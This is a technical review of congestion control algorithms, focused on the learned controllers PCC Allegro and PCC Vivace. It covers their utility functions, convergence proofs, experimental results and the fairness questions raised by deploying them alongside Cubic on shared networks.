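# Learned congestion control: PCC, its successors and the obstacles to safe deployment

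## What congestion control does and what a learned controller changes

Congestion control is the part of a computer's networking software that decides how fast to send data over a shared network. It runs on the sending machine, usually inside TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol, which carries much of the Internet's web and file traffic) or its newer alternative, QUIC. Engineers have written its rules by hand since the late 1980s, and most traffic still follows such rules. Since about 2013, researchers have also built learned controllers, which find a sending rate by experiment or follow rules produced by automated optimisation on simulated networks.

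Data crosses the Internet in packets, blocks of up to about 1,500 bytes, and packets from many unrelated senders share the same links. The slowest link on a path is its bottleneck. When packets reach the bottleneck faster than it can forward them, they wait in a buffer in the router's memory, and when the buffer is full the router discards new arrivals. *TCP ex Machina* (Winstein and Balakrishnan, 2013) gives the example of a house with a 10 Mbps (megabits per second) connection where two people upload a video at the same time. They might get 5 Mbps each, or one might get 9 and the other 1. The split usually depends on the software in the two computers rather than on anything in the network, and neither computer can observe the other.

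A sender infers the state of the network mainly from the receiver's acknowledgements, which let it measure round-trip time and detect lost packets. Some routers also mark packets to warn of a growing queue, but many paths give no such warning. Jacobson (1988), in *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, pointed out that a sender can learn from a dropped packet that demand is too high, but gets no signal when its connection is using less than its fair share. Every controller, hand-written or learned, must therefore find spare capacity by sending more and observing what happens.

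### Windows, rates and queues

A controller can set the sending rate and the congestion window. The sending rate is how much data the sender puts on the network per second, and the congestion window limits how much sent data can be unacknowledged at once. The round-trip time (RTT) is the time from sending a packet to receiving its acknowledgement. A sender gets one window of data through per round trip, so its rate is roughly the window divided by the RTT. The base RTT is the RTT when all the queues are empty.

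The window should equal the bandwidth-delay product (BDP), which is the bottleneck's capacity multiplied by the base RTT. This is the amount of data that fills the path without any of it waiting in a queue. Several of the tests in *PCC* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2015) used a 100 Mbps path with an RTT of 30 milliseconds. The BDP of that path is 100,000,000 bits per second × 0.030 seconds = 3,000,000 bits, or 375 KB, which is about 250 full-size packets.

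On a 100 Mbps link with a 30-millisecond RTT, the bandwidth-delay product (BDP) is 375 KB. With a window of half that, the link is idle half the time and the sender gets 50 Mbps. At 375 KB the sender gets the full 100 Mbps and the queue stays empty. At 750 KB it still gets 100 Mbps, but the extra 375 KB sits in the buffer and the RTT doubles to 60 milliseconds. If the buffer holds one BDP (engineers usually give buffer sizes as multiples of the BDP), it is now full, and the router drops the next packet. In *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance*, Chiu and Jain (1989) use "knee" for the point where extra load starts to add delay instead of throughput, and "cliff" for the point where packets start to be lost.

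### Congestion collapse and the rule that followed it

In October 1986, throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits per second to 40. This was the first of a series of congestion collapses, and Jacobson traced much of the cause to TCP itself. If no acknowledgement arrives before a timeout, a TCP sender assumes the packet is lost and sends it again. The usual formula for setting the timeout coped with a network load of at most 30%. Above that, senders retransmitted packets that were only late, and the duplicates lengthened the queues, which delayed more packets. In one trace of a connection starting up, the sender used only 35% of the available bandwidth and sent some of the data five times.

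Jacobson's repairs included a better timer and the congestion window itself. A new connection begins with a window of one packet and doubles it every round trip, a phase called slow start. After that it adds about one packet per round trip, and it halves the window on a loss. The scheme treats loss as a sign of congestion. Jacobson defended this by arguing that under 1% of packets were damaged in transit on most paths, but also noted that the scheme tolerates random damage only up to about one packet per window. That limit was a loss rate of 12% or more for the eight-packet windows of the day, but it is 0.4% for the 250-packet window above, so the scheme tolerates less random loss as networks get faster.

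The rule of adding a constant and cutting by a fraction is called additive increase with multiplicative decrease, or AIMD. Jacobson, who had copied the scheme from Jain, stated it "without justification", and Chiu and Jain supplied the argument. If two senders share a 100 Mbps link, one at 70 Mbps and the other at 10, and each adds 10, they reach 80 and 20 and fill the link. Both then halve, to 40 and 10. Adding the same amount to both left the gap between them at 60, and halving both cut it to 30. They next fill the link at 65 and 35, then at 57.5 and 42.5, and continue to move towards equal shares. The gap would never close if both senders subtracted a constant instead of halving, and their ratio would never change if they multiplied on the way up as well as on the way down.

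The proof assumes an idealized network with one bottleneck, where every sender receives the same one-bit signal at the same moment and reacts in step. Chiu and Jain say that nobody can guarantee convergence when feedback delays differ drastically. Delays do differ on real networks, and a TCP sender that adds one packet per round trip increases its sending rate faster when its round trip is shorter.

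### Cubic and BBR

Classical AIMD in TCP goes by the name of Reno, and its trouble is speed of recovery. At 10 Gbps (gigabits per second) and an RTT of 100 milliseconds, the window is about 83,000 packets. After one halving, adding a packet per round trip takes well over an hour to get back. Cubic, now the default in Linux, Windows and Apple systems, replaces the straight climb with a curve. Xu, Ha and colleagues, in *RFC 9438*, its specification, have the sender store the window at which the last loss occurred, W_max, cut the window to 0.7 of its size, and then grow it with the time t since the cut:

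W(t) = C·(t − K)³ + W_max, with C = 0.4

K is the time the curve needs to return to W_max. Growth is fast at first, slows near W_max, and then speeds up again if no loss occurs. In the 10 Gbps case, K is about 40 seconds. On short or slow paths, where Reno does well, Cubic also computes the window Reno would have had and uses the larger of the two. Cubic is still loss-based, so it fills whatever buffer is available, and random loss sharply reduces its throughput. On a 100-millisecond path with 1% loss, it reaches about 3 Mbps, however fast the link is.

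That last figure comes from *BBR Congestion Control* (Cardwell, Swett and Beshay, 2026), the current specification of Google's hand-designed alternative, which describes version 3 (BBRv3). BBR estimates the path's bandwidth and base RTT instead of waiting for a buffer to overflow. It takes the highest recent delivery rate as the bandwidth and the lowest RTT of the past ten seconds as the base RTT, multiplies them to get the BDP, and spaces out its packets to match the estimated bandwidth. Periodically, it sends faster for a brief time to look for more bandwidth, tolerating up to 2% loss in a round trip, and then slower to drain the resulting queue. If it needs a fresh RTT estimate, it cuts the data in flight to about half the estimated BDP for at least 200 milliseconds.

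BBR also relies on assumptions. The lowest RTT approximates the base RTT only if every flow through the bottleneck uses BBR. If one of them uses Cubic, the lowest RTT includes delay from part of Cubic's queue. Acknowledgements that arrive in batches can also make a path look faster than it is. BBR therefore caps each bandwidth sample at the sending rate, but Cardwell and colleagues concede that the estimate can still be too high. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets Internet standards, adopted BBR in October 2024 and, according to Swett's *BBR Congestion Control Draft* (2026), aims to publish it as an experimental specification.

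### Fairness and friendliness

A flow is one connection's stream of packets, and fairness is how evenly competing flows divide a bottleneck. For two flows the simplest measure is the goodput ratio, the smaller flow's rate of useful delivered data divided by the larger's. For any number of flows there is Jain's index, which Chiu and Jain write as

F = (x₁ + … + xₙ)² / (n · (x₁² + … + xₙ²))

where each x is one flow's share. Equal shares score 1, and one flow taking everything scores 1/n.

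A controller is friendly if it takes no more from a conventional flow than another conventional flow would. Fairness scores don't measure this, because they don't show which flow got the larger share. Suppose a new controller shares a 100 Mbps link with a Cubic flow, where two Cubic flows would have had 50 Mbps each. If the Cubic flow gets 80 Mbps and the new flow gets 20, the new controller is friendly but the split is unfair, with a goodput ratio of 0.25 and a Jain's index of about 0.74. If the shares are reversed, both scores stay the same, but the Cubic flow has lost 30 of its 50 Mbps. This proportional loss to a competitor is called harm, and here it is 60%.

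Some designers want the friendly but unfair outcome. *CCLab* (Chen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes TCP LP, a controller that watches for early signs of delay so that it can yield to other traffic. Jain's index can also hide starvation when many flows share a link. If nine flows get equal shares and a tenth gets nothing, the index is still 0.9. Whether equal shares are the right target is also unsettled. Two Cubic flows with different RTTs divide a link in inverse proportion to those RTTs, and Xu and colleagues defend this as reasonable while noting that there is no consensus on the best ratio.

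### Three kinds of learning

Dong and colleagues argue against fixed rules using the example of a single lost packet, whose cause determines how the sender should respond. If the sender itself is causing congestion, it should slow down. If a shallow buffer happened to overflow, backing off slightly is enough. If a faster competitor caused the loss, the sender should hold its rate, and if the loss was not caused by congestion but by, for example, a radio error, the sender should hold or raise its rate. Halving the rate is right only in the first case. This objection is weaker against BBR, a later algorithm that does not treat each loss as a reason to halve, but BBR still depends on its designers having guessed correctly in advance what a path's measurements mean.

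Remy, the program in *TCP ex Machina*, generates a table of congestion control rules before deployment, and the table does not change afterwards. The designer supplies a range of networks, a model of when users send, and an objective such as log(throughput) − δ·log(delay), where δ sets the importance of delay. Each rule covers a range of values for three measurements (the smoothed gap between acknowledgements, the smoothed gap between the sends they acknowledge, and the latest RTT divided by the lowest). It gives a multiplier for the window, an amount to add to it, and a minimum time between packets. The search starts with one rule for all situations. Remy simulates it on at least 16 random networks, tries roughly a hundred changes, keeps the best, and repeats until no change improves the objective. Later it splits the most frequently used rule into eight and continues the search. A few hours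 on a large server produced tables of 162 to 204 rules.

In a simulation of eight senders on a 15 Mbps link, one such table gave 1.7 times Cubic's median throughput and cut median queueing delay by a factor of 3.4. Those conditions were within the range the designers had specified. Performance dropped outside that range, and a table designed for exactly 15 Mbps quickly lost its advantage as the actual link speed moved away from that value. When Remy shared a link with Cubic, its performance depended on whether the designers had included a buffer-filling competitor in the simulations. Winstein and Balakrishnan had not yet tested Remy on a real network and could not fully explain why its rules worked.

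PCC (Performance-oriented Congestion Control) learns during the connection instead. It sends at one rate for a monitor interval (one or two RTTs) and uses a utility function to compute a score from the resulting throughput and loss. It then repeats this at a slightly different rate and moves towards the rate with the better score. PCC has no training range that network conditions could fall outside, but it has to discover on each live path what Remy works out in a simulator.

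Remy and PCC also treat selfish senders differently. Winstein and Balakrishnan argue that congestion collapse would follow if every sender pursued only its own throughput, so Remy looks for the best table on the assumption that everyone uses it. Dong and colleagues let each sender maximise its own utility function, which penalises loss, and prove that PCC senders on a single bottleneck then settle at equal rates. This result depends heavily on what goes into the utility function. Neither argument covers the most common case, a link shared with Cubic.

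Reinforcement learning trains a policy, generally a neural network, by trial, error and reward. In Aurora, the policy maps a recent history of latency, throughput and loss to a change of rate. In Orca, it periodically adjusts the window of a conventional TCP sender. *CCLab* also describes Sage, whose policy is learned from recorded data of existing controllers. The motivating example in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (2018), the Aurora paper, is a link whose capacity switches between 20 and 40 Mbps every five seconds, where the ideal sender would follow each switch. Designers usually freeze the policy after training. A frozen policy is as fixed as one of Remy's tables and just as exposed to conditions that nobody simulated, and its weights are much harder to read than 200 rules.

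### Who pays for a mistake

Conventional controllers can slow other traffic too. A single large upload over a cable modem with an oversized buffer can delay a video call by two seconds or more. But network operators have had well over a decade to learn how Cubic behaves. A learned controller can respond in ways its designers never specified, and if it learns online, it does so on live traffic. PCC constantly runs trials on the user's own data, and some give misleading results, for example when another sender starts mid-trial and makes the wrong rate look better.

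Even a small trial can affect other senders. If several senders exactly fill the 100 Mbps path and one of them tests an extra 5 Mbps for 60 milliseconds, the trial adds 37.5 KB to the queue, about 25 packets, and raises everyone's RTT by 3 milliseconds. This is harmless if the buffer has room. If the buffer is already full, the router drops about 25 packets, some of which may belong to other senders. A Cubic sender that loses even one cuts its window by 30%. The sender running the trial is scored only on its own throughput, loss and delay, so its score omits the harm to others.

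Dong and colleagues therefore suggested deploying PCC first where it would not compete with strangers' traffic, on links with a single owner or on satellite services that already isolate each customer's bandwidth. They conceded that PCC's default utility function is not friendly to TCP on the public Internet, but argued that it is about as unfriendly as a web browser that opens several TCP connections at once, which browsers were already doing.

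## PCC Allegro: choosing a sending rate by experiment

Dong and colleagues published the first version of PCC, now called PCC Allegro, in 2015. It is based on the argument that no fixed response to a lost packet suits every cause of loss. They call the conventional approach, in which designers assign fixed responses to specific events, "hardwired mapping". They argue that adding more signals doesn't solve the problem. TCP Illinois, a conventional controller, responds to delay as well as loss, but in their tests with 0.7% random loss, its throughput was less than a tenth of PCC's.

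A PCC sender compares two sending rates instead of trying to identify the cause of a loss. Suppose it loses a packet at 100 Mbps and then tries 105 Mbps. If its own traffic has filled the link, the higher rate brings more loss and no more throughput, so the sender slows down. If a bad radio link is dropping packets at random, the loss rate stays about the same and the throughput rises, so the sender speeds up.

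### Scoring a rate

A monitor interval lasts a random 1.7 to 2.2 RTTs, or long enough to send ten packets if that takes longer. On a path with a 30-millisecond RTT, this is about 60 milliseconds. The last acknowledgements arrive roughly one RTT after the interval ends, but the sender starts the next interval without waiting to score the previous one. Every trial carries the user's own data.

The default utility function is

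u = T · S(L − 0.05) − x · L, where S(y) = 1 / (1 + e^(αy))

Here x is the sending rate, L is the fraction of packets lost, and T = x(1 − L) is the throughput. S is a sigmoid that falls smoothly from close to 1, when loss is well under 5%, to close to 0, when loss is a little over 5%. It is exactly one half at 5%. The constant α sets how sharply S falls, and must be at least 100 for the proofs to hold.

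With α = 100, a sender at 100 Mbps scores about 96 when it loses 1% of its packets, 42.5 at 5%, and −9 at 10%. On a 100 Mbps link that the sender has to itself, with a full buffer, sending at 100 Mbps scores 99 and sending at 105 Mbps scores 51. On a faster link with 1% random loss, the same two rates score 96 and 101.

Allegro's default utility function has no term for delay. A growing queue does not lower the sender's utility until the buffer overflows, so Allegro tends to fill buffers, much as Cubic does.

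### From scores to a rate

A new connection starts at about two packets per RTT and doubles its rate every interval. On a 100 Mbps path with a 30-millisecond RTT, it starts at 0.8 Mbps and passes 100 Mbps on the seventh doubling. TCP's slow start ends at a packet loss, but PCC keeps doubling until the score falls, then returns to the previous rate. Dong (2017) adds, in the doctoral thesis *Consistent High Performance and Flexible Congestion Control Architecture*, that the sender doubles again without waiting for each score, so it can overshoot for another interval before the bad score arrives.

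The sender then runs two pairs of trials around its current rate r. Each pair tests r(1 + ε) and r(1 − ε) in random order. The step ε starts at 0.01, so a sender at 100 Mbps tries 101 Mbps and 99 Mbps twice each. If the same rate scores higher in both pairs, the sender moves to that rate. Otherwise, it stays at 100 Mbps and runs four more trials with ε raised by 0.01, up to a maximum of 0.05. Raising ε helps because a bigger difference in rate is easier to tell from noise. Each set of four trials takes about a quarter of a second on this path.

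After a clear result, the sender keeps going in the same direction with growing steps:

rₙ = rₙ₋₁ · (1 + n · 0.01 · d)

where n counts the intervals since the decision and d is +1 for up or −1 for down. From 101 Mbps, the next five rates upwards are 102.0, 104.1, 107.2, 111.5 and 117.0. When the score drops, the sender returns to the rate before the drop and runs the four trials again.

The repetition matters because a single comparison is very noisy. At 100 Mbps, an interval holds about 490 packets, and with 1% random loss the sender loses five of them on average. By chance, it can easily lose three in one interval and seven in the next. That difference changes the score by about 3 points, while the 2 Mbps difference between the trial rates changes it by only about 2. In one setting that Dong and colleagues tested, adding the second pair of trials cut the variance of the rate by 35% and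 lengthened convergence by only 3%.

Two agreeing pairs are weak evidence. If the scores were pure noise, the pairs would still agree half the time, and the sender would change its rate for no reason. The method also assumes that the change in rate caused the change in score. This can be wrong if another sender starts during the trials, or if an attacker on the path deliberately interferes with them.

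### Why loss needs a cut-off

Dong and colleagues began with a simpler utility function, throughput minus the rate of lost data: u = T − x · L = x(1 − 2L). This utility is positive as long as the sender loses fewer than half its packets. When many senders share a link, each adds little to the total loss, so each gains by sending faster until the loss rate is close to 50%.

The exact figure follows from the model of loss in Dong's thesis. If the senders' rates add up to X on a link of capacity C, and X is more than C, the link drops the excess and everyone's loss rate is L = 1 − C/X. For n equal senders who each pick their best rate given the others', the loss settles at

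L = (n − 2) / (2(n − 1))

Without the sigmoid, the loss rate would be 25% for three senders, 44% for ten, and just under 50% for a very large number. The sigmoid prevents this by removing nearly all the reward for throughput once loss passes 5%. The total sending rate then stays between the link's capacity, C, and 20C/19, at which loss is exactly 5%.

### The equilibrium theorem

A stable state, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of rates at which no sender can raise its score by changing its rate alone. Dong and colleagues prove that if n PCC senders with this utility function share one bottleneck, and α is at least both 100 and 2.2(n − 1), exactly one such state exists, and all its rates are equal. They also prove that if every sender repeatedly raises or lowers its rate by a fraction ε, whichever improves its score, each rate ends up between (1 − ε)² and (1 + ε)² times the equal share. With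 ε = 0.01, each rate is within about 2% of the equal share.

Their example is a 100 Mbps link with flow A at 90 Mbps and flow B at 10. With α = 100 and steps of 1%, the scores are:

| Flow | Rate tried (Mbps) | Total on the link (Mbps) | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.9 | 100.9 | 0.9% | 87.8 |
| A | 89.1 | 99.1 | 0 | 88.5 |
| B | 10.1 | 100.1 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| B | 9.9 | 99.9 | 0 | 9.8 |

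A, the larger flow, slows down while B speeds up. When A adds 1%, it causes nine times as much loss as B does, and its penalty for that loss applies to nine times as much traffic. Chiu and Jain's proof that senders never become more equal if they both increase and decrease by multiplication doesn't apply here, because it assumed that all senders move in the same direction at the same time.

The example is simpler than the theorem, which requires at least three senders in the version in Dong's thesis. This condition is necessary because, with two senders and α = 100, a split of 60 and 40 Mbps is also stable. Either sender would lower its score by changing its rate alone.

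The convergence proof makes the stronger assumptions that all senders update at the same moment, that each judges its rate change as if the others' rates were fixed, and that scores are exact and arrive without delay. The algorithm in the proof also takes fixed steps, without the repeated trials, growing ε or acceleration of the real one. Dong and colleagues thought these simplifications reasonable and conjectured that the result would hold if senders updated at different times, but they did not prove it. They supported it with an experiment in which four PCC flows joined a 100 Mbps link at 500-second intervals and shared it more evenly than four Cubic flows did, over both short and long periods.

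Neither theorem covers Cubic, which does poorly at the equilibrium because the total sending rate always exceeds capacity, so some packets are always being lost. With four senders and α = 100, the loss rate is about 1.1%, and at that rate Cubic can use only a small fraction of a fast link.

### The tests of 2013 to 2015

The largest experiment ran for two weeks in December 2013. Dong and colleagues sent data from six sites to 85 machines of PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research servers, which made 510 paths. On each path they ran Cubic for 100 seconds, waited 500 seconds, and ran PCC for 100 seconds. PCC's throughput was 5.52 times Cubic's at the median and more than ten times Cubic's on 41% of the paths.

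These figures predate BBR, and Cubic was easy to beat on long paths with some random loss. On a smaller set of 85 paths, the team also tested SABUL, a protocol for moving scientific data that sets a sending rate and tolerates random loss. PCC beat SABUL by a median factor of only 1.41, although SABUL lost 11% of its packets on average and PCC lost 3%. A hand-designed protocol could therefore achieve much of PCC's advantage over Cubic, but with more loss.

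Tests on emulated links show where the advantage came from. On a 100 Mbps link with a 30-millisecond RTT, PCC kept over 95% of the achievable throughput until random loss reached 1%, and 74% at 2% loss. Its throughput was 10 times Cubic's at 0.1% loss and 37 times at 2%. (The paper's introduction gives the factor of 37 as a comparison with TCP Illinois, but the factor for Illinois in the detailed results is 16.) At 6% random loss, PCC fell to 3% of the achievable throughput. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off, which applies whether or not the sender caused the loss. The cut-off protects shared links from PCC, but it relies on the assumption that loss above about 5% means congestion.

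The team also tested small buffers on the same link with no random loss. PCC reached 90% of capacity with a buffer of 9 KB, or six packets. Cubic reached 2% with that buffer and needed one 13 times as large to reach 90%. PCC spaces its packets evenly and ordinary TCP does not, which could explain some of the difference, so the team also tested a version of Reno with evenly spaced packets. It reached 30%, so spacing accounts for part of the difference but not most of it.

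PCC also coped with sudden changes in network conditions. On a link whose bandwidth, RTT and loss rate were reset to random values every five seconds, PCC averaged 44.9 Mbps, which was 83% of the best possible and 14 times Cubic's throughput. PCC did less well on short transfers, which leave it little time to experiment. Downloads of 100 KB typically took about as long as with TCP, but on a busy link the slowest 5% took about 20% longer than with TCP.

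### Was the gain taken from other traffic?

A controller can achieve high throughput on the Internet by taking bandwidth from other traffic. This cannot explain the gains in the emulated tests above, which had no competing TCP flows, but it could explain those on the 510 Internet paths, which did carry other traffic. Dong and colleagues checked this possibility in February 2015 with a second utility function that penalises delay. It divides the score by the RTT and includes another factor that depends on how the RTT changed since the previous interval.

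They measured how friendly this version was on emulated links of 10 to 90 Mbps with buffers of one BDP. In eight of nine combinations of bandwidth and RTT, a Cubic flow did better against the new version of PCC than against another Cubic flow, and in the ninth it did about equally well. They also sent data from the University of Illinois to 134 PlanetLab machines with both versions. The median gain over TCP was 4.38 times with the friendlier version and 5.19 times with the default. The default was less than 3% faster than the friendlier version on 50 of the paths, and its median advantage on the other 84 was 14%.

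This is good evidence that most of the gain came from capacity that Cubic had left unused. The friendlier version's median gain was 25 times on paths between continents but only 2.33 times within one, which fits Cubic's known poor performance with long RTTs and random loss. But the check depends on the second function being friendly on those paths, and the team had measured its friendliness only against a single Cubic flow with one buffer size. They acknowledge that the check does not rule out unfriendliness. There is also no proof that senders using the second function converge to equal rates, as there is for the first.

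### The case for deployment

PCC is easy to install because it requires changes only to the sender's software, not to routers, receivers or the packet format. Deciding where it can run without harming other traffic is harder. Dong and colleagues wanted to start on isolated networks, such as a content delivery company's own backbone or bandwidth reserved by a laboratory.

The argument for using PCC on links where every sender uses it is sound, because there is no traffic from other protocols to harm and the network comes closest to the one in the theorems. PCC also outperformed Cubic on nine reserved 800 Mbps connections between American research sites, averaging between 624 and 818 Mbps, compared with 79 to 547 for Cubic. The obstacles were practical, as the prototype had trouble spacing packets accurately and handling many flows at once. By 2017, Dong had built PCC into Google's QUIC software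 and run preliminary comparisons with Cubic on Google's production infrastructure.

The argument for using PCC on the open Internet is weaker. Dong and colleagues found that one PCC flow with the default function took about as much bandwidth as 13 parallel TCP connections. That was the default number for Internet Explorer 11, which could open up to 17, so they concluded that PCC was unlikely to make matters dramatically worse. But Chrome's default was six. If TCP connections divide a 100 Mbps link equally, a single TCP download gets 50 Mbps beside one other connection, 14 beside Chrome's six, and half that, 7, beside Internet Explorer's 13. The test also ran the parallel connections at full speed for 100 seconds, whereas a browser usually opens them for a page that loads in a few seconds.

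Browsers were also moving away from the practice. *HTTP/2 connection coalescing* (2016) describes how Edge and Safari opened one connection to each host name with HTTP/2, instead of the six usual with HTTP/1. A 2022 email from Bishop to the HTTP working group includes the draft standard's rule that clients should not open more than one connection to the same host and port. Pages that spread their content over many host names still open many connections, but 13 is no longer a sensible measure of normal behaviour.

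Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain’s Fairness Index*, object to this kind of comparison in principle. They list the 2015 PCC paper among several whose designers argue that some unfairness to existing traffic is acceptable, and note that the field has not agreed how much. They argue that allowing a new controller to do as much harm as the worst existing traffic is too loose, because a rare bad case can then become common. A stricter rule would allow only the harm that the same transfer would do if it used the existing controller. The rule they prefer is slightly more generous, since it also allows the new flow to do as much harm as the existing flow would have done to it. When both users are making the same kind of long download over similar paths, both rules set the limit at the harm one Cubic flow does to another, and a PCC flow that behaves like 13 connections far exceeds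 it.

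## PCC Vivace: following the slope of a utility function

PCC Allegro uses the scores from a pair of trials only to choose the direction of the next rate change. On a 100 Mbps link, a sender at 95 Mbps and a sender at 300 Mbps both begin with trials 1% above and below their current rate, even though the second sender's scores show that it is far too fast. *PCC Vivace* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2018) keeps Allegro's monitor intervals and trial rates but bases the size of each step on how much the score changes between the two rates. It also replaces the utility function with one that both penalises delay and has a convergence proof, a combination that Allegro lacked.

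### A utility function that includes delay

At the end of each monitor interval, which lasts one RTT, a Vivace sender computes

u = x^t − b · x · (dRTT/dt) − c · x · L

As before, x is the sending rate, here in Mbps, and L is the loss rate. The slope of the RTT, dRTT/dt, is how many seconds of delay the path gains per second. The t in dRTT/dt is time, but the t in x^t is a constant. The defaults are t = 0.9, b = 900 and c = 11.35.

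The first term increases with the sending rate, with diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 11 Mbps adds 0.71 to the score, but going from 100 to 101 adds only 0.57. The other two terms subtract penalties for rising delay and for loss, each in proportion to the sender's rate.

A penalty on the RTT itself would mislead a sender that is already too fast. Suppose it sends at 200 Mbps for 30 milliseconds on a 100 Mbps link with a base RTT of 30 milliseconds and a large buffer. The queue grows by 375 KB, and the RTT climbs from 30 to 60 milliseconds. The sender then tries 190 Mbps for another 30 milliseconds, which is still too fast, and the RTT climbs from 60 to 87 milliseconds. The average RTT is higher in the second interval, so the sender would receive a larger penalty for slowing down. But the slope of the RTT falls from 1.0 to 0.9, so one interval at the lower rate is enough to show that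 slowing down helped.

Dong's thesis extends Allegro's loss model to include delay. While the buffer has room, the RTT's slope is (S − C)/C, where S is the senders' total rate and C is the link's capacity. The value of b follows from this formula.

The constant b determines how many senders can share a link without building a queue. For n senders, the condition is

b ≥ t · n^(2−t) · C^(t−1)

Dong and colleagues chose 1,000 senders on a 1,000 Mbps link, which gives a penalty coefficient of exactly 900. Each sender then sends at 1 Mbps. Sending one more Mbps would increase its reward by about 0.9, but it would also raise the RTT's slope by 0.001, adding a penalty of 900 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.9. No sender gains by going faster, so in theory the queue stays empty. With fewer senders, each has a higher rate and incurs a larger penalty for the same increase, so the penalty is far stronger than necessary.

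The constant c determines how much random loss a sender tolerates. With a fixed loss rate p and no queue, raising the rate x increases utility as long as t · x^(t−1) is greater than c · p. This holds up to the link's capacity C only if c is at most t · C^(t−1)/p. With p = 0.05 and C = 100 Mbps, that limit is about 11.36, in line with the published value of 11.35. The tolerance falls as speed rises, so a sender with c = 11.35 tolerates about 6% random loss at 10 Mbps but only 4% at 1,000 Mbps.

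### From the slope to a new rate

As in Allegro, a new connection doubles its rate until its score falls. After that, a sender at rate r tries r(1 + ε) and r(1 − ε) in the next two intervals, with ε = 0.05. If the scores are u₁ and u₂, it estimates the slope of the utility as

γ = (u₁ − u₂) / (2εr)

and changes its rate by m · θ₀ · γ. The conversion factor θ₀ is 1. The multiplier m, which Dong and colleagues call the confidence amplifier, starts at 1 and grows with each further decision in the same direction, through 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on. It returns to 1 when the direction changes.

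A second rule initially caps the change at 5% of the current rate. If the calculated change exceeds the cap, the cap rises by 10 percentage points for the next decision, and it falls when the calculated changes get smaller. The cap protects against false readings. For example, a burst of unrelated loss during the slower trial would produce a huge slope in favour of speeding up.

Suppose a sender is alone at 110 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link whose buffer still has room. Its two trials come out as follows:

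| Trial rate (Mbps) | RTT slope | Reward for speed | Delay penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115.5 | 0.155 | 71.8 | 16,112 | −16,040 |
| 104.5 | 0.045 | 65.6 | 4,232 | −4,167 |

The scores differ by about 11,874 over a gap of 11 Mbps, so the slope is about −1,079. If the sender used this slope directly as its rate change, it would cut its rate by 1,079 Mbps, almost ten times its current rate. The cap limits the cut to 5.5 Mbps, so the new rate is 104.5 Mbps.

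By contrast, at 50 Mbps on the same link with an empty queue, the slope is only 0.61, so the first increase is 0.6 Mbps. The sender relies on the confidence amplifier to speed up and needs about ten decisions in a row to reach 100 Mbps. With the default constants, the cap determines most cuts and the amplifier determines most increases. The measured slope sets the size of a cut only when the penalties are small. For example, in a version of Vivace without the delay term (b = 0), a sender at 110 Mbps facing a full buffer would measure a slope of about −10.8, close to the cut it needs.

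Several other rules deal with noise. To find the RTT's slope, the sender fits a straight line through the RTTs of all the packets in the interval instead of comparing the first with the last. It treats a slope smaller than 0.01 as zero, so over a 30-millisecond interval it ignores changes of less than 0.3 milliseconds. If the faster trial shows less loss than the slower one, something else probably changed on the path, so the sender repeats both trials. If the same rate has the higher utility again, the sender averages the two slopes; otherwise it discards the first result. In one set of tests, this double-checking cut the loss among competing Vivace flows from nearly 7% to 5%. If any of an interval's packets are still unaccounted for after four RTTs, the sender halves its rate.

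### The no-regret guarantee

Dong and colleagues took this method from online learning, a branch of machine learning and game theory. In online learning, as *MPCC* (Gilad, Rozen-Schiff and colleagues, 2020) describes it, a decision-maker picks an option at each step and learns its value only afterwards. The theory needs no model of how the environment produces those values, so it suits a sender that can't observe the rest of the network.

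The standard measure of success is regret. If u_k is the utility function under the conditions of interval k, and x_k is the rate the sender chose, then

regret after N intervals = max over fixed x of Σ u_k(x) − Σ u_k(x_k)

An algorithm has the no-regret property if its average regret per interval shrinks to zero or below as N grows. In the long run, the sender does at least as well as if it had known the best single rate from the start. Dong's proof uses Zinkevich's theorem that repeatedly stepping along the slope achieves this for concave utility functions with bounded slopes. The exponent t = 0.9 makes the utility function concave. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the network conditions.

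The no-regret guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares Vivace only with the best fixed rate. If the link that alternates between 20 and 40 Mbps has almost no buffer and drops any excess, the best fixed rate is 20 Mbps, which has a utility of 14.8 throughout. A sender that followed every change would average 21.2. A sender that stayed at 20 Mbps forever would have no regret, even though it would leave half the link unused whenever the capacity was 40 Mbps. Dong and colleagues respond that if regret vanishes within some period from any starting point, the comparison holds separately within every such period. How useful this is depends on how fast Vivace adapts, and their evidence for that is experimental.

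The comparison also holds fixed the conditions that the sender experienced. Suppose Vivace sends at 30 Mbps beside a Cubic flow at 70 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link. The calculation keeps the Cubic flow at 70 Mbps, so a Vivace sender at 50 Mbps would have overloaded the link by 20 Mbps. On a real link, the Cubic flow would have lost packets and slowed down. We can therefore infer little from the no-regret guarantee about what a more or less aggressive Vivace would have achieved against a competitor that reacts.

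Vivace's software also runs a different algorithm from the one in its proofs. The proofs cover an idealized textbook method, which starts with very large steps and shrinks them towards zero. On a network, that method could swing a sender's rate between 1 and 500 Mbps within tens of milliseconds, and later adjust it too slowly to use newly free capacity. Vivace sensibly starts with small steps instead and enlarges them as its confidence grows.

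### Equal shares in theory and practice

Dong and colleagues prove that if any number of Vivace senders share one bottleneck and use the same utility function, their rates converge to a single stable state in which all rates are equal. Unlike the theorem for Allegro, this one covers a utility function with a delay term. They show that the senders are playing a "socially concave" game, in which the sum of all the scores is a concave function of the rates (it curves downwards) and each sender's score is a convex function of the others' rates (it is straight or curves upwards). Even-Dar and colleagues had shown earlier that when players in such a game use no-regret strategies, their average choices converge to an equilibrium. A stricter version of social concavity makes the equilibrium unique. The rates must then be equal, because swapping two unequal rates would produce a second equilibrium.

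The proof has a weak point in its formula for the RTT's slope, (S − C)/C, which is negative whenever the total rate S is below the capacity C. On a real link, the RTT stops falling when the queue is empty. With an empty queue and the default constants, a split of 90 and 10 Mbps on a 100 Mbps link is also stable, because either sender would incur a heavy delay penalty by speeding up and lose throughput by slowing down.

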